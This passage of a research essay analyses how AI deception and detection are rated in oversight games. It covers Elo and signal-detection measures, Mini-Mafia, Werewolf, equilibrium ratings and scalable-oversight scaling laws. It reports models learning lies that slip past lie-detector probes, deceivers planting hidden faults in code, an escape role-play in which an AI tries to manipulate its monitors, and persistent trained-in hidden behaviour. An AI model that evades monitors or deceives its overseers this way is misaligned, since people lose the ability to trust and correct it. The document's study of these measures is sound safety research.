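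When every leak could be detected this way, a perfect score was possible, and a 20-line program achieved it. Nine language models averaged only 60.9%. The more capable ones didn't do noticeably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Xu then retested seven of the models after adding a sentence to the instructions that asked them to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. In a game with equal numbers of leaks and honest answers, where each correct verdict counts as a win, that improvement would raise their rating by about 220 points.

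Comparing two models' detection ratings is fair only if both models had the same evidence and instructions. Even then, one model may rate higher because it needs less guidance, and the order could change if both were told what to look for.

### Why false alarms have to count

When the conversation contained no evidence, some of Xu's models approved almost everything and others blocked almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the honest answers. Neither could tell leaks from honest answers, but if every case in a game were a leak, Llama would win about 2% of the time and Sonnet about 81%, which would put Sonnet's rating more than 900 points higher.

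If every case involves a real deceiver, a detector that flags everything wins every game, because its only possible mistake is to accuse someone honest. Party games like Mafia limit this strategy because the players can vote out only one person at a time, and voting out an innocent villager brings the mafioso closer to winning. When the detector judges one case at a time, the organisers have to include some honest cases and penalise the detector for flagging them.

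Scoring such a detector takes two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of deceptive cases that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, combines them into a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that a detector gives each case a suspicion score and flags every case above some threshold. If the scores of honest and deceptive cases follow two normal curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

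Here is an example with two detectors. The last column is each detector's approximate rating lead over the deceivers if it plays only against real deceivers.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 0 |
| A, medium threshold | 84% | 16% | 2 | 290 |
| A, low threshold | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 650 |
| B, flags 90% of cases at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | 380 |

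A's rating rises by 650 points as its threshold falls, though it gets no better at distinguishing lies from honest answers. B can't distinguish them at all, but its rating is higher than A's at the medium threshold.

By the same calculation, listeners in *WOLF* distinguished deception from honesty poorly. They correctly detected deception in 702 of the 1,228 cases where the speaker admitted it (57%), and raised a false alarm in 213 of the 483 cases where the speaker claimed to be honest (44%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.33. Agarwal and colleagues report an overall hit rate of 48%, which doesn't match their own counts. By comparison, an AUROC of 99% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3 if the scores follow normal curves with the same spread.

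The threshold can also affect what researchers conclude about larger models. In their study of lie-detector oversight, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models on simulated reviewers' choices between a truthful answer and a deceptive one. A probe checked each answer first and sent any it flagged to a careful reviewer who penalised lies. The rest went to a cheap reviewer who usually preferred a lie to the truth. The models therefore had an incentive to learn lies that the probe missed. The researchers set the probe's threshold to give hit rates between 60% and 99%, and measured how often the trained models lied without the probe noticing.

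At a hit rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to 14% for one with 405 billion. The improvement with size was well supported at hit rates of 80% or more but only weakly supported below that. If the researchers had tested only a detector that catches 60% of lies, they might have concluded that size makes little difference.

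The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the probe's training data. When that data resembled the data used to train the model, the probe wrongly flagged under 3% of honest answers at a hit rate of 90% for all but the smallest models. The false-alarm rate exceeded 30% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models when the probe was trained on a different dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model training on its own answers, a probe trained on other models' answers wrongly flagged more than half of the honest answers at high hit rates.

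At high hit rates, though, models trained with a probe from a different dataset told about as few undetected lies as models trained with a well-matched probe. A score that counted only missed lies would therefore have rated the two probes about equally. Their false alarms would still make them very different to use, because most of what a deployed model writes is presumably honest. Given 10,000 honest answers and 10 lies, a detector with a 90% hit rate catches 9 of the lies. It also flags 300 honest answers at a 3% false-alarm rate, or 3,000 at 30%.

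How much those false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If a person has to read each one, 3,000 may be far too many. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried penalising every flagged answer automatically. The models ended up about as honest as before, even in a test where the probe wrongly flagged roughly half of the honest answers. But the researchers didn't check whether penalising so many honest answers made the models worse at other things.

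## When a single number per role does not predict who wins

Elo ratings assume that the log odds of a deceiver winning are proportional to the deceiver's rating minus the detector's, a property called additivity. If deceiver A is 100 points better than deceiver B against one detector, A must therefore be 100 points better than B against every detector. The formula cannot represent a model that is unusually good at fooling one kind of detector.

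Suppose three deceivers have different styles. One stays vague, one tells confident false stories, and one says only true things but leaves out what matters. Three detectors each have a blind spot for one of these styles and are good at catching the other two. The deceivers win this often:

| | Detector X (misses vagueness) | Detector Y (misses confident lies) | Detector Z (misses omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
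| Vague deceiver | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Confident liar | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Omitter | 30% | 30% | 90% |

Every player wins half its games, so all six get the same rating and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match. This prediction is off by 40 percentage points in three matches and by 20 points in the other six.

The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The vague deceiver beats X, X beats the confident liar, the confident liar beats Y, Y beats the omitter, the omitter beats Z, and Z beats the vague deceiver. No ranking of the six players fits all of these results.

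### Cycles and styles in real games

Go programs provide a real example. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) analyses results from seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, and the policy version beat Zen every time, yet Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings pick the wrong favourite in two of these three matches, giving the value version a 41% chance against the policy version and a 58% chance against Zen.

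Balduzzi and colleagues propose giving each player extra numbers that describe its style. With two extra numbers per program, the method predicts the right favourite in all three of the same matches, and each prediction is within six percentage points of the result. However, the method uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight programs, to fit only 28 pairings, so a close fit to known results doesn't tell us much about how well it would predict new ones.

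*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* applies a similar approach to language models. It fits a small set of skills to about 38,000 matches in 30 games, and scores a model's ability to win separately from its ability to get through a game without timing out or repeating invalid moves.

Foaster's Werewolf benchmark suggests that a deceiver's style might work against some opponents and fail against others. In each game, one model plays two wolves and another plays four villagers, and each model gets separate Elo ratings as a wolf and as a villager. xAI's Grok 4 played its two wolves as a tightly coordinated pair. In a game against OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the seer correctly exposed one of the wolves, who then claimed to be the real seer and accused her of being the wolf. His partner backed him up, and the remaining villager helped them vote her out. Against a village of Alibaba's Qwen3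 models, the coordination gave the wolves away, because the villagers noticed that whenever one wolf came under suspicion, the other rushed to defend it.

The related model grok-4-fast played quietly and waited for the village to make mistakes. In one game the seer, played by Grok 4, correctly accused it on the first day. grok-4-fast calmly called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village voted out the seer. The same style failed against a village of GPT-5 models, which announced in advance how they would vote and break ties.

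These stories suggest that style matters, but they aren't evidence against Elo, because ordinary ratings also predict that a wolf will beat weak villages and lose to strong ones. GPT-OSS finished last in Foaster's first ranking and GPT-5 finished first. To show that style matters, we'd need two deceivers whose order changes with the opponent. For example, Grok 4 might do better than grok-4-fast against one village and worse against another.

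Foaster's benchmark is too small to settle this. The first round had 210 matches, ten for each pair of its seven models. Foaster has since added models, and its write-up now discusses ten. If the roles were split evenly, each model played the wolves only five times against each opponent. A model that wins three of five matches could have a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

A single number can also mislead when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. Player 1 is the best and player 3 the worst, but Elo can rank player 2 first because its lopsided record against player 3 raises its rating so much.

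The same thing can happen in an oversight game. Suppose that deceiver A fools a strong detector 30% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, while deceiver B fools the strong one 5% of the time and the weak one 90% of the time. The best-fitting ratings put B about 119 points above A, which implies that B fools the strong detector 22% of the time and A 13%. A company that uses the strong detector and relies on these ratings would therefore worry more about B, even though A fools that detector more often.

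Bertrand and colleagues remedy this by giving each player two numbers instead of one. When there is no cycle, their formula in effect multiplies the usual gap in strength by a positive number for each player, which sets how decisive that player's games are. A player with a low multiplier has results close to 50% against everyone. The method predicted results in real games, including chess and StarCraft II, significantly better than Elo did.

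### Mini-Mafia

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, a study of language models, Costa and Vicente (2025) found that a similar multiplier helps to explain who wins a deception game. Their game, Mini-Mafia, reduces Mafia to a single conversation. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a random villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors hold two rounds of public discussion and then vote on whom to arrest, without seeing each other's votes. The town wins if the vote goes against the mafioso. Since the mafioso and the detective will normally vote for each other, the surviving villager usually decides the game.

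The job of catching the deceiver is therefore divided between two players. The detective knows the truth and has to get someone to believe it, while the villager knows nothing and has to judge whom to trust. Costa and Vicente's formula for the deceiver's chance of winning, p, has a number for each role:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the deceiver's odds, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the sensitivity of the villager, who acts as judge, to the difference between m and d. If v were 1 for every judge, this would be the Elo formula in different units, with a gap of 1 between m and d equal to about 174 rating points.

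Costa and Vicente derive the formula from three assumptions: the log odds depend only on v and on the gap x between m and d; a judge votes at random when x is 0, whatever its sensitivity v; and a judge with a v of 0 votes at random, whatever the gap. Up to second order, the log odds could contain a constant and terms in v, x, v², x² and v × x. The log odds must be 0 whenever x is 0, which rules out the constant and the terms in v and v². They must also be 0 whenever v is 0, which rules out the terms in x and x². Only v × x remains, and its coefficient can be absorbed into the choice of units.

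This approximation works best when the gap is small. With a large gap, terms beyond second order can matter, and the assumptions don't rule all of them out.

Costa and Vicente tested ten models, which could fill the three roles in 1,000 ways. They played 140 of these combinations 100 times each, for 14,000 games. In each combination, one of five models filled two roles and any of the ten filled the third, so no game had three different models.

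They then tested the formula on results that weren't used to fit it. They withheld 28 combinations at a time, estimated the 30 numbers from the other 112, and predicted the deceiver's win rate in the withheld ones. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and actual win rates, was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 they report for always predicting 50%.

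The published win counts suggest that the formula beat a tougher baseline than always predicting 50%, which would score about 0.052 on those counts. Always predicting the deceivers' average win rate of 35.4% would score about 0.031. The formula's typical error was about 8.5 percentage points, compared with almost 18 for predicting the average. With 100 games per combination, luck alone would produce an error of about 4.5 points, so the formula captures most of the variation but not all of it.

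An additive formula might also have beaten a constant guess, so that result doesn't show that multiplying by v is right. The win counts are more direct evidence against an additive formula. When Grok 3 Mini played both the mafioso and the judge, replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with Llama 3.1 8B as the detective cut the town's wins from 97 in 100 to 28. With Mistral 7B in both of those roles, the same replacement cut the town's wins from 66 to 26. The town's odds fell by a factor of about 83 with Grok and about 5.5 with Mistral. Under an additive formula those factors would be equal, and the difference is too large to be luck.

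The rankings differed a lot from role to role. Grok 3 Mini was the best judge, with 85.7% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more expensive model, was the worst at 50.6%, about the same as random guessing. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective, and it revealed its information in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of its games. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst detective, and it never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games.

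These scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, the models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the original ones. Mafiosos also won more often when they spoke last, taking 41.5% of those games compared with 35.4% overall.

### How a better judge can help the deceiver

In the Mini-Mafia formula, a judge's sensitivity doesn't favour either side. It magnifies the advantage of whichever of the other two players is more convincing. The table gives the deceiver's chance of winning:

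| Judge's sensitivity (v) | Deceiver more convincing (m − d = 1) | Detective more convincing (m − d = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

Replacing a judge whose v is 0.1 with one whose v is 2 cuts the deceiver's chance of winning from 48% to 12% if the detective is the more convincing player, and raises it from 52% to 88% if the deceiver is.

Elo can't represent this with one number per detector, because a higher detection rating always means a better chance against every deceiver, but in Mini-Mafia, which judge is better depends on who else is playing. Rating each pair of a detective and a judge as a single detector would take 100 ratings for ten models instead of 20. These ratings would still be wrong whenever two judges differ in sensitivity, because a more sensitive judge also magnifies the differences between deceivers.

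A truthful player can come across worse than a liar. In one game, Mistral 7B played the detective, Charlie, but referred to Charlie as someone else. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, took this as a sign of guilt and voted against Charlie, so the mafioso won. Something similar could happen at a company where a monitoring tool collects evidence about an AI system and an engineer reviews it. If the tool explains itself badly and the AI system explains itself well, an engineer who pays close attention to their explanations might make worse decisions than one who pays little.

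However, the experiments barely test this prediction, because in each game the same model played both the mafioso and the judge. We therefore can't tell what changing only the judge would have done. The best evidence comes from the games with Llama as the detective, where the deceiver should have had the largest advantage. Deceivers did win between 72% and 83% of those games. But Grok 3 Mini was the most sensitive judge, which should have pushed the result furthest from 50%, and the lowest win rate, 72%, came from the games where it played both roles. The formula's largest errors were also in games where it predicted a high chance of the deceiver winning, which is where a sensitive judge is supposed to help the deceiver.

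Judges also seem to have styles that v can't capture. With GPT-5 Mini as both mafioso and detective, the town won 98% of games when Grok 3 Mini was the judge and 93% when Claude Opus 4.1 was. With Mistral 7B in both roles, the town won 70% with Grok but only 43% with Opus. The formula can't account for this, because the gap between m and d is the same for both judges and should help the town with both if it helps with either. Opus's results with the other models suggest that the town should have won about 60% or more of the Mistral games that Opus judged.

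### Equilibrium ratings on Kaggle Game Arena

Another response to these problems is to change which opponents count. Google DeepMind and the machine-learning competition site Kaggle run Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play each other. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that the platform was adding Werewolf. The chess leaderboard uses Elo, but the Werewolf leaderboard uses an "Equilibrium Rating". Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held its top two places at the launch in February 2026.

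Kelly leaves the explanation of the method to a technical post by Kaggle. The method shares its name with one that Liu, Gemp and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), so Kaggle probably uses that method or something close to it.

The method is meant to solve a problem with copies. Suppose we add two more copies of detector X, which misses vagueness, to the three-style example. The vague deceiver now wins 66% of its games and the other two each win 42%, so Elo puts the vague deceiver 171 points ahead of them, even though no deceiver has become better at lying. This could easily happen in practice, because a tournament may include several models from one company that share blind spots.

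Balduzzi and colleagues use the table of win rates to define a second game. One player picks a deceiver and the other picks a detector, and each may pick at random with any probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. We then score each deceiver by how often it beats the equilibrium mix of detectors, rather than the average detector.

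In the example, the equilibrium gives a third of the weight to each of the three kinds of detector, and every deceiver wins half the time. Three copies of X would share one third, so the scores wouldn't change. The method also handles the deceivers with one strong and one weak opponent better than Elo does. The strong detector is the better choice against both deceivers, so it gets all the weight. A then scores 30% and B scores 5%, which is the right order for a company that uses the strong detector.

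Liu and colleagues define a model's rating as the amount a player would gain by switching to that model while everyone else keeps to the equilibrium:

rating of a model = payoff from always choosing it − payoff at the equilibrium

No player at an equilibrium can gain by switching strategies, so the best possible rating is 0. With win rates as the payoffs, A's rating is 0 and B's is −25 percentage points.

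Liu and colleagues' main contribution is to extend this to games with more than two players, where there can be many equilibria that give different ratings. *Deviation Ratings*, a related paper from 2025, notes that an earlier extension of this kind didn't guarantee protection against copies. To choose an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues start with players who choose almost at random, gradually make them more responsive to payoffs, and track their choices until they reach an equilibrium. Copies could distort the starting point, because a strategy with ten copies would begin with ten times the weight. The method prevents this by using a measure of randomness that treats identical strategies as one.

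They tried the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the better of two answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first in the ratings, so it may have been favouring its own answers, as they acknowledge. They then added copies of prompts that it did badly on. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500.

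They also ran a simulation of developers who keep releasing whichever new model will get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models specialised in the skills the prompts tested most, while equilibrium ratings led them to improve across a wider range of skills. Similarly, developers who tune detectors for a high Elo rating might get very good at catching the most common style of lying in the tournament and neglect other styles.

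Equilibrium ratings require a result for every combination of players, and the number of combinations grows quickly as a game adds roles. Elo can work with a fraction of the pairings. We also can't convert equilibrium ratings into win probabilities. If B is 25 points behind A, we can't infer from that how often B would fool any detector other than the equilibrium mix.

They can also jump when the results barely change. In the example, A fools the weak detector 40% of the time. If that figure were 31%, B would still be 25 points behind. If it were 29%, the weak detector would do better against A, so the equilibrium would mix the two detectors and A and B would tie. Telling 29% from 31% with confidence would take thousands of games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibria can jump like this.

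The Werewolf leaderboard is limited as a measure of deception because it gives each model one rating for its play as both werewolf and villager. Kaggle's post, *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026), presents the game as a test of communication, teamwork and negotiation. A company that wants to know how well Gemini 3 Pro deceives would need its werewolf results separately.

### Testing the ratings on withheld pairings

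Researchers can check whether one number per role is enough before they publish any ratings. They set aside some of the deceiver-detector pairings, fit the ratings to the rest, and predict the win rates in the withheld pairings. They need to withhold every game in a pairing, because otherwise a method with many numbers per player could score well by fitting each pairing's win rate separately. Every player also needs enough remaining games to link it to the others.

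The test would catch the problem in the example with three styles. Suppose we withhold the vague deceiver's games against detector X. The vague deceiver looks weak, because it wins only 30% of its other games, and X looks strong, because it loses only 30% of its other games. Elo predicts that the vague deceiver will win 11% of the withheld games, but it wins 90%.

Real results will be less clear-cut, so judging the size of the error requires a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the error from luck alone, which for evenly matched players is typically about 7 percentage points with 50 games per pairing, or 5 points with 100. A sensible upper limit is the error from always guessing the average win rate. Ratings are a good summary of the results if their error is close to the lower limit, but they leave out most of what happened if it is closer to the upper limit.

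The average error can hide failures in the matches that matter most, so researchers should also check lopsided matches separately. Mini-Mafia's formula did well on average but had its largest errors where it gave the deceiver a high chance of winning. It would also make sense to withhold games between the strongest deceivers and the strongest detectors, since people are most likely to use the ratings to predict those results.

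If the predictions fail, researchers should publish the full table of win rates, with the number of games used to calculate each one. Even a table for 14 deceivers and 14 detectors fits on a page. A company could then find the detector most like its own and see which deceivers fool it most often.

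## How the ratings change with general capability in four oversight games

A table of win rates covers only models that have already played, but companies usually want to know about the next model. It will be more capable than any in the table, and older, weaker models may have to oversee it. To predict how those games will go, companies need to know how deception and detection ratings change with general capability.

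Engels and colleagues tested 14 language models, mostly between February and April 2025. Their *general capability index*, a single number for a model's broad ability, was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to 1377 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of four games, every model played as the deceiver against every model as the detector. Two of the games had only 13 models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play one and the service hosting Google's Gemini Pro had dropped it before the other was run.

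They then plotted each model's deception and detection ratings against its Arena rating. The slope of the resulting line, called the *scaling slope*, is the number of rating points a role gains for each point of general capability. With a slope of 0.5, a model 100 Arena points stronger than another has a rating 50 points higher, which raises an even chance of winning to 57%. With a slope of 1.5, the difference is 150 points and the chance rises to 70%.

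A rule change that hurts every deceiver equally lowers their ratings but doesn't change the slope of those ratings against general capability. Comparing the two roles' slopes can therefore show which role improves faster as models become more capable, at least under the games' rules, even though comparing the ratings directly can't show which role a model is better at.

### A curve with a floor and a ceiling

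Engels and colleagues expected each role's ratings to follow a curve with three parts. If g is a model's general capability, then:

- rating = floor, when g is below g1
- rating = floor + slope × (g − g1), when g is between g1 and g2
- rating = ceiling, when g is above g2

Below g1, a model plays so badly that a little extra capability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above g2, more capability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The paper acknowledges that the straight line between g1 and g2 is a simplification. It calls the curve a "double ReLU" because it is the difference between two ReLUs, functions that stay at zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line.

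They first tested the curve on a counting game that involves no deception. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after each later turn. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose in the middle, and levelled off once the models found the winning strategy.

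So the curve can describe a real game, but this game was almost certain to have a ceiling because it has a perfect strategy. Nobody knows whether a deception game has a perfect strategy. The height of the ceiling may not mean much, because a program that plays perfectly and moves first never loses, so its results put no upper limit on its rating.

Most games won't show all three parts, because the models may all be above the floor or below the ceiling. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted four versions of the curve to each set of ratings: a straight line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and the full curve. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion:

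AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of values that the fit can adjust, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of that curve. The straight line has two adjustable values, and the full curve has four. The researchers choose the version with the lowest AIC, so each extra value has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including. This makes them less likely to mistake noise for a floor or ceiling, but AIC is too lenient with samples as small as these 14 models.

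The criterion also can't detect a ceiling above the strongest model tested. Selecting a straight line shows only that the ratings hadn't clearly levelled off by an Arena rating of about 1377.

### What happened in each game

| Game | Deception ratings as capability rises | Detection ratings as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise | Rise faster |
| Debate | Stay flat | Rise |
| Backdoor Code | Rise faster | Rise |
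| Wargames | Stay mostly flat | Rise |

In Mafia, with one mafioso and five villagers, both roles' ratings rose roughly linearly with general capability. The detectors' line was steeper, the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found in *Among Us*. If the pattern held, oversight would get easier as both sides improved by the same amount. However, the same model plays all five villagers, so a more capable detector improves five players and a more capable deceiver only one. The detectors might have gained less if only one villager had improved at a time, but Engels and colleagues didn't try villages of mixed strength.

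In Debate, the two debaters are the deceivers, and the judge, who picks an answer after reading three rounds of argument, is the detector. The main results use 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Judges' ratings rose with general capability, but debaters' ratings didn't. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, which test reading and logic. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, both ratings stayed mostly flat as capability increased.

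In Backdoor Code, the deceiver adds a hidden fault to a program drawn from a set of 225 competition-level problems. Deceivers had up to five attempts to produce a working fault, and the majority of the detector's five verdicts decided the game. Both roles' ratings rose with general capability, and the deceivers' rose faster. But the deceivers' ratings started much lower, and even the strongest deceivers won only about half their games against the weakest detectors.

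The deceivers' steep slope reflects more working faults rather than better hiding, and this source of improvement has a limit. If the detectors miss half of all working faults, a deceiver that goes from 60% working faults to 100% raises its success rate from 30% to 50%, which is worth 147 points. After that, its rating can't rise unless it gets better at hiding faults. The detectors' slope is also hard to interpret, because they saw only programs that contained working faults, so a model that had become more likely to flag any program would have gained points too.

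In Wargames, the role-played escape game, the detector plays the system that monitors the AI. In each of five simulated months, both players send a list of five planned actions to the model that narrates the story. Detectors' ratings rose with capability, while deceivers' ratings barely changed.

### Why debaters seem not to improve

Each debate contest pairs one debating model with one judging model, so the same model argues both sides. A debater's rating therefore measures how often judges choose the wrong answer after hearing that model argue against itself. The flat line for debaters is the most hopeful result for oversight if it means that a more persuasive liar is no more likely to mislead a judge, but a liar in these contests always faces the same model as its opponent.

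The debaters' rating can stay flat as models become more capable, even if they get much better at defending false answers, because an equal improvement in defending true answers cancels this out. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, and both debaters then become more persuasive by the equivalent of 200 rating points. The judge is still right 75% of the time, and the debaters' rating doesn't change. If only the liar improves by 200 points, the judge's accuracy falls to about 49%.

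Engels and colleagues say they expected the flat line because the debaters oppose each other. They also call the result promising, since a specialised overseer might stay effective against extremely persuasive agents. That follows only if every persuasive liar faces an equally persuasive opponent who is telling the truth. A company can arrange this by running two copies of one model against each other, provided both copies really try to win, but not when an AI system reports on its own work and nobody equally capable can argue back.

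Researchers could test whether debaters get better at lying by varying the liar while keeping the truthful debater the same. They can't tell from results in which both debaters improve together. For example, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier study in which stronger debaters made judges only modestly more accurate, which is consistent with the two sides' gains mostly cancelling out.

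The judges' ratings may rise with general capability simply because more capable models know more, rather than because they judge better. They may have known the answers to many of the TruthfulQA questions before the debate began. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites evidence that larger models are more accurate on TruthfulQA if their prompt encourages them to be helpful, honest and harmless. To separate knowledge from judgement, we'd need to compare each judge with the same model answering the questions alone.

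In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate on three sets of expert-level questions, whose answers a weak judge was less likely to know. The judges were weaker than the debaters. Judges who read a standard debate were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the debaters' two answers at random. Judges were right 62.1% of the time when the debaters could change their minds and were asked to find their exact point of disagreement.

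A stronger judge might have done better on the expert questions too, so this doesn't contradict the rising line for judges. But it suggests that a debate may add little when the judge can't work out the answer independently, as is the case when overseeing very capable systems. The collaborative method doesn't solve the problem of deception either. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally try to be accurate, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods to a similar degree.

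### Whether the narrator holds deceivers back

The Wargames line may be flat for a different reason. The narrator is always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the players and had the second-highest Arena rating of the 14 models. A plan works only if the narrator understands it and finds it convincing, so a deceiver far more capable than the narrator might not score higher with a better plan. Its rating would then level off near the narrator's ability, however well it could deceive a real monitor.

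The detectors' results count against the simplest form of this explanation, because their plans went through the same narrator and the more capable detectors still won more often. For the explanation to hold, the narrator would have to reward good monitoring but miss improvements in escape plans. This is possible, because recognising a sensible precaution may be easier than following a complicated plan, but the experiment doesn't test it.

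The narrator also made up part of the story, despite instructions not to add details to the players' plans. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist the AI tried to manipulate was a "Dr. Anya Sharma", who seems to be a character from a chatbot website. The result depends less on either player as the narrator invents more of the story.

Engels and colleagues also suggest that stronger deceivers may not have won more because the models used similar strategies. They had the narrator score how much each deceiver used eight broad strategies, and the scores were much alike across models. But this is the same narrator that might be missing differences between plans. Replaying the games with a weaker and a stronger narrator would be a better test. If the deceivers' slope rose with a stronger narrator, the flat line would be due more to the limits of Gemini 2.0 Flash as narrator than to deception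 itself.

### Fourteen models, one index and instructed deception

The models cover a narrow range of general capability. The strongest and weakest are 274 Arena points apart, which by the Elo formula means that people would prefer the strongest model's answer about 83% of the time. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Only three had Arena ratings above 1300, and two of those were versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the upper end of each line is based on very few models.

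With only 14 models, a difference in slope has to be large to be convincing. If the ratings typically fell about 50 points from the line, two slopes would have to differ by about 0.5 before we could rule out luck. In Debate, the ratings may also be noisy. If each pair of models debated each of the 20 questions once, luck alone could move an evenly matched pair's win rate by about 22 percentage points either way. Averaging over many opponents makes a rating less noisy, but every pair debated the same 20 questions.

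Chatbot Arena, the index of general capability, measures which answers people like, so a model can score higher without becoming more capable. This matters especially for Mafia and Debate, where players win by persuading others. Some of the rise in the Mafia ratings could come from charm that also raises a model's Arena score. Engels and colleagues suspect that human preferences explain why some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve in the counting game.

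A poor index of general capability can't easily explain why one role's rating rises faster than the other's, because both lines use the same Arena ratings. If GPT-4o is 250 points better than a small Llama model as a villager but only 100 points better as a mafioso, the villager rating has risen more, whatever index we use. The choice of index has a much greater effect on each line's slope and on any forecast that extends it.

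All the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that training models to be adversarial would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with the commercial models in their set. A model that deceives because of its training might have had much more practice. The slopes would also be wrong if more capable models followed the instructions to deceive less fully, since weaker play by the most capable models would flatten the deceivers' line.

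Studies of trained models disagree on the direction of the trend. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models under a lie detector that caught most lies, the larger models ended up telling fewer undetected lies. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work in which researchers trained hidden behaviour into models and then tried to remove it with safety training, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. These experiments measure different things, and neither gives a slope we could compare with those from the four games. Still, they make it risky to assume that a slope from instructed deception would apply to a model that had learned to deceive.

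Results for other safety measures also disagree. On jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites one study in which larger models were easier to break, another in which those trained on human feedback were harder to break, and a third that found no relationship between size and vulnerability within model families. Four oversight games are unlikely to cover all the ways the two roles could change with capability.

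### Nested oversight

If a detector is much less capable than the deceiver, people can put other models in between. In *nested oversight*, they use a model they trust to check a somewhat more capable one. If the second model passes, they trust it too and use it to check a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues used their slopes to estimate how often this would work and how many steps would be best.

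More steps make each check easier, because the two models are closer in capability, but every check has to succeed. The calculation uses two gaps between the final deceiver and the first detector. The general gap, A, is the difference in their general capability, and the domain gap, D, is the deceiver's rating in the game minus the detector's. If both slopes are 1 and the n steps are equal in size, the chance that every check succeeds is

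[1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))]^n

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. The rules must strongly favour detectors in this case, because a deceiver with a 400-point lead in general capability is only level with the detector in the game. The chances are:

| Steps | Rating gap at each step | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
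| 2 | −200 | 76% | 57.7% |
| 3 | −267 | 82% | 55.7% |

Two steps are best here. A third step makes each check a little more reliable, but not enough to make up for the extra chance of failure.

Nesting doesn't help if the rules favour neither side. When the general and domain gaps are both 400 points, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the two gaps are equal and both slopes are 1. As the rules favour detectors more and more strongly, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of general gap.

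"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses the slopes measured in its four games to estimate how often oversight would succeed, assuming that no ratings level off. With a gap of 400 general Elo points and the best number of oversight steps, the estimated success rates are 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

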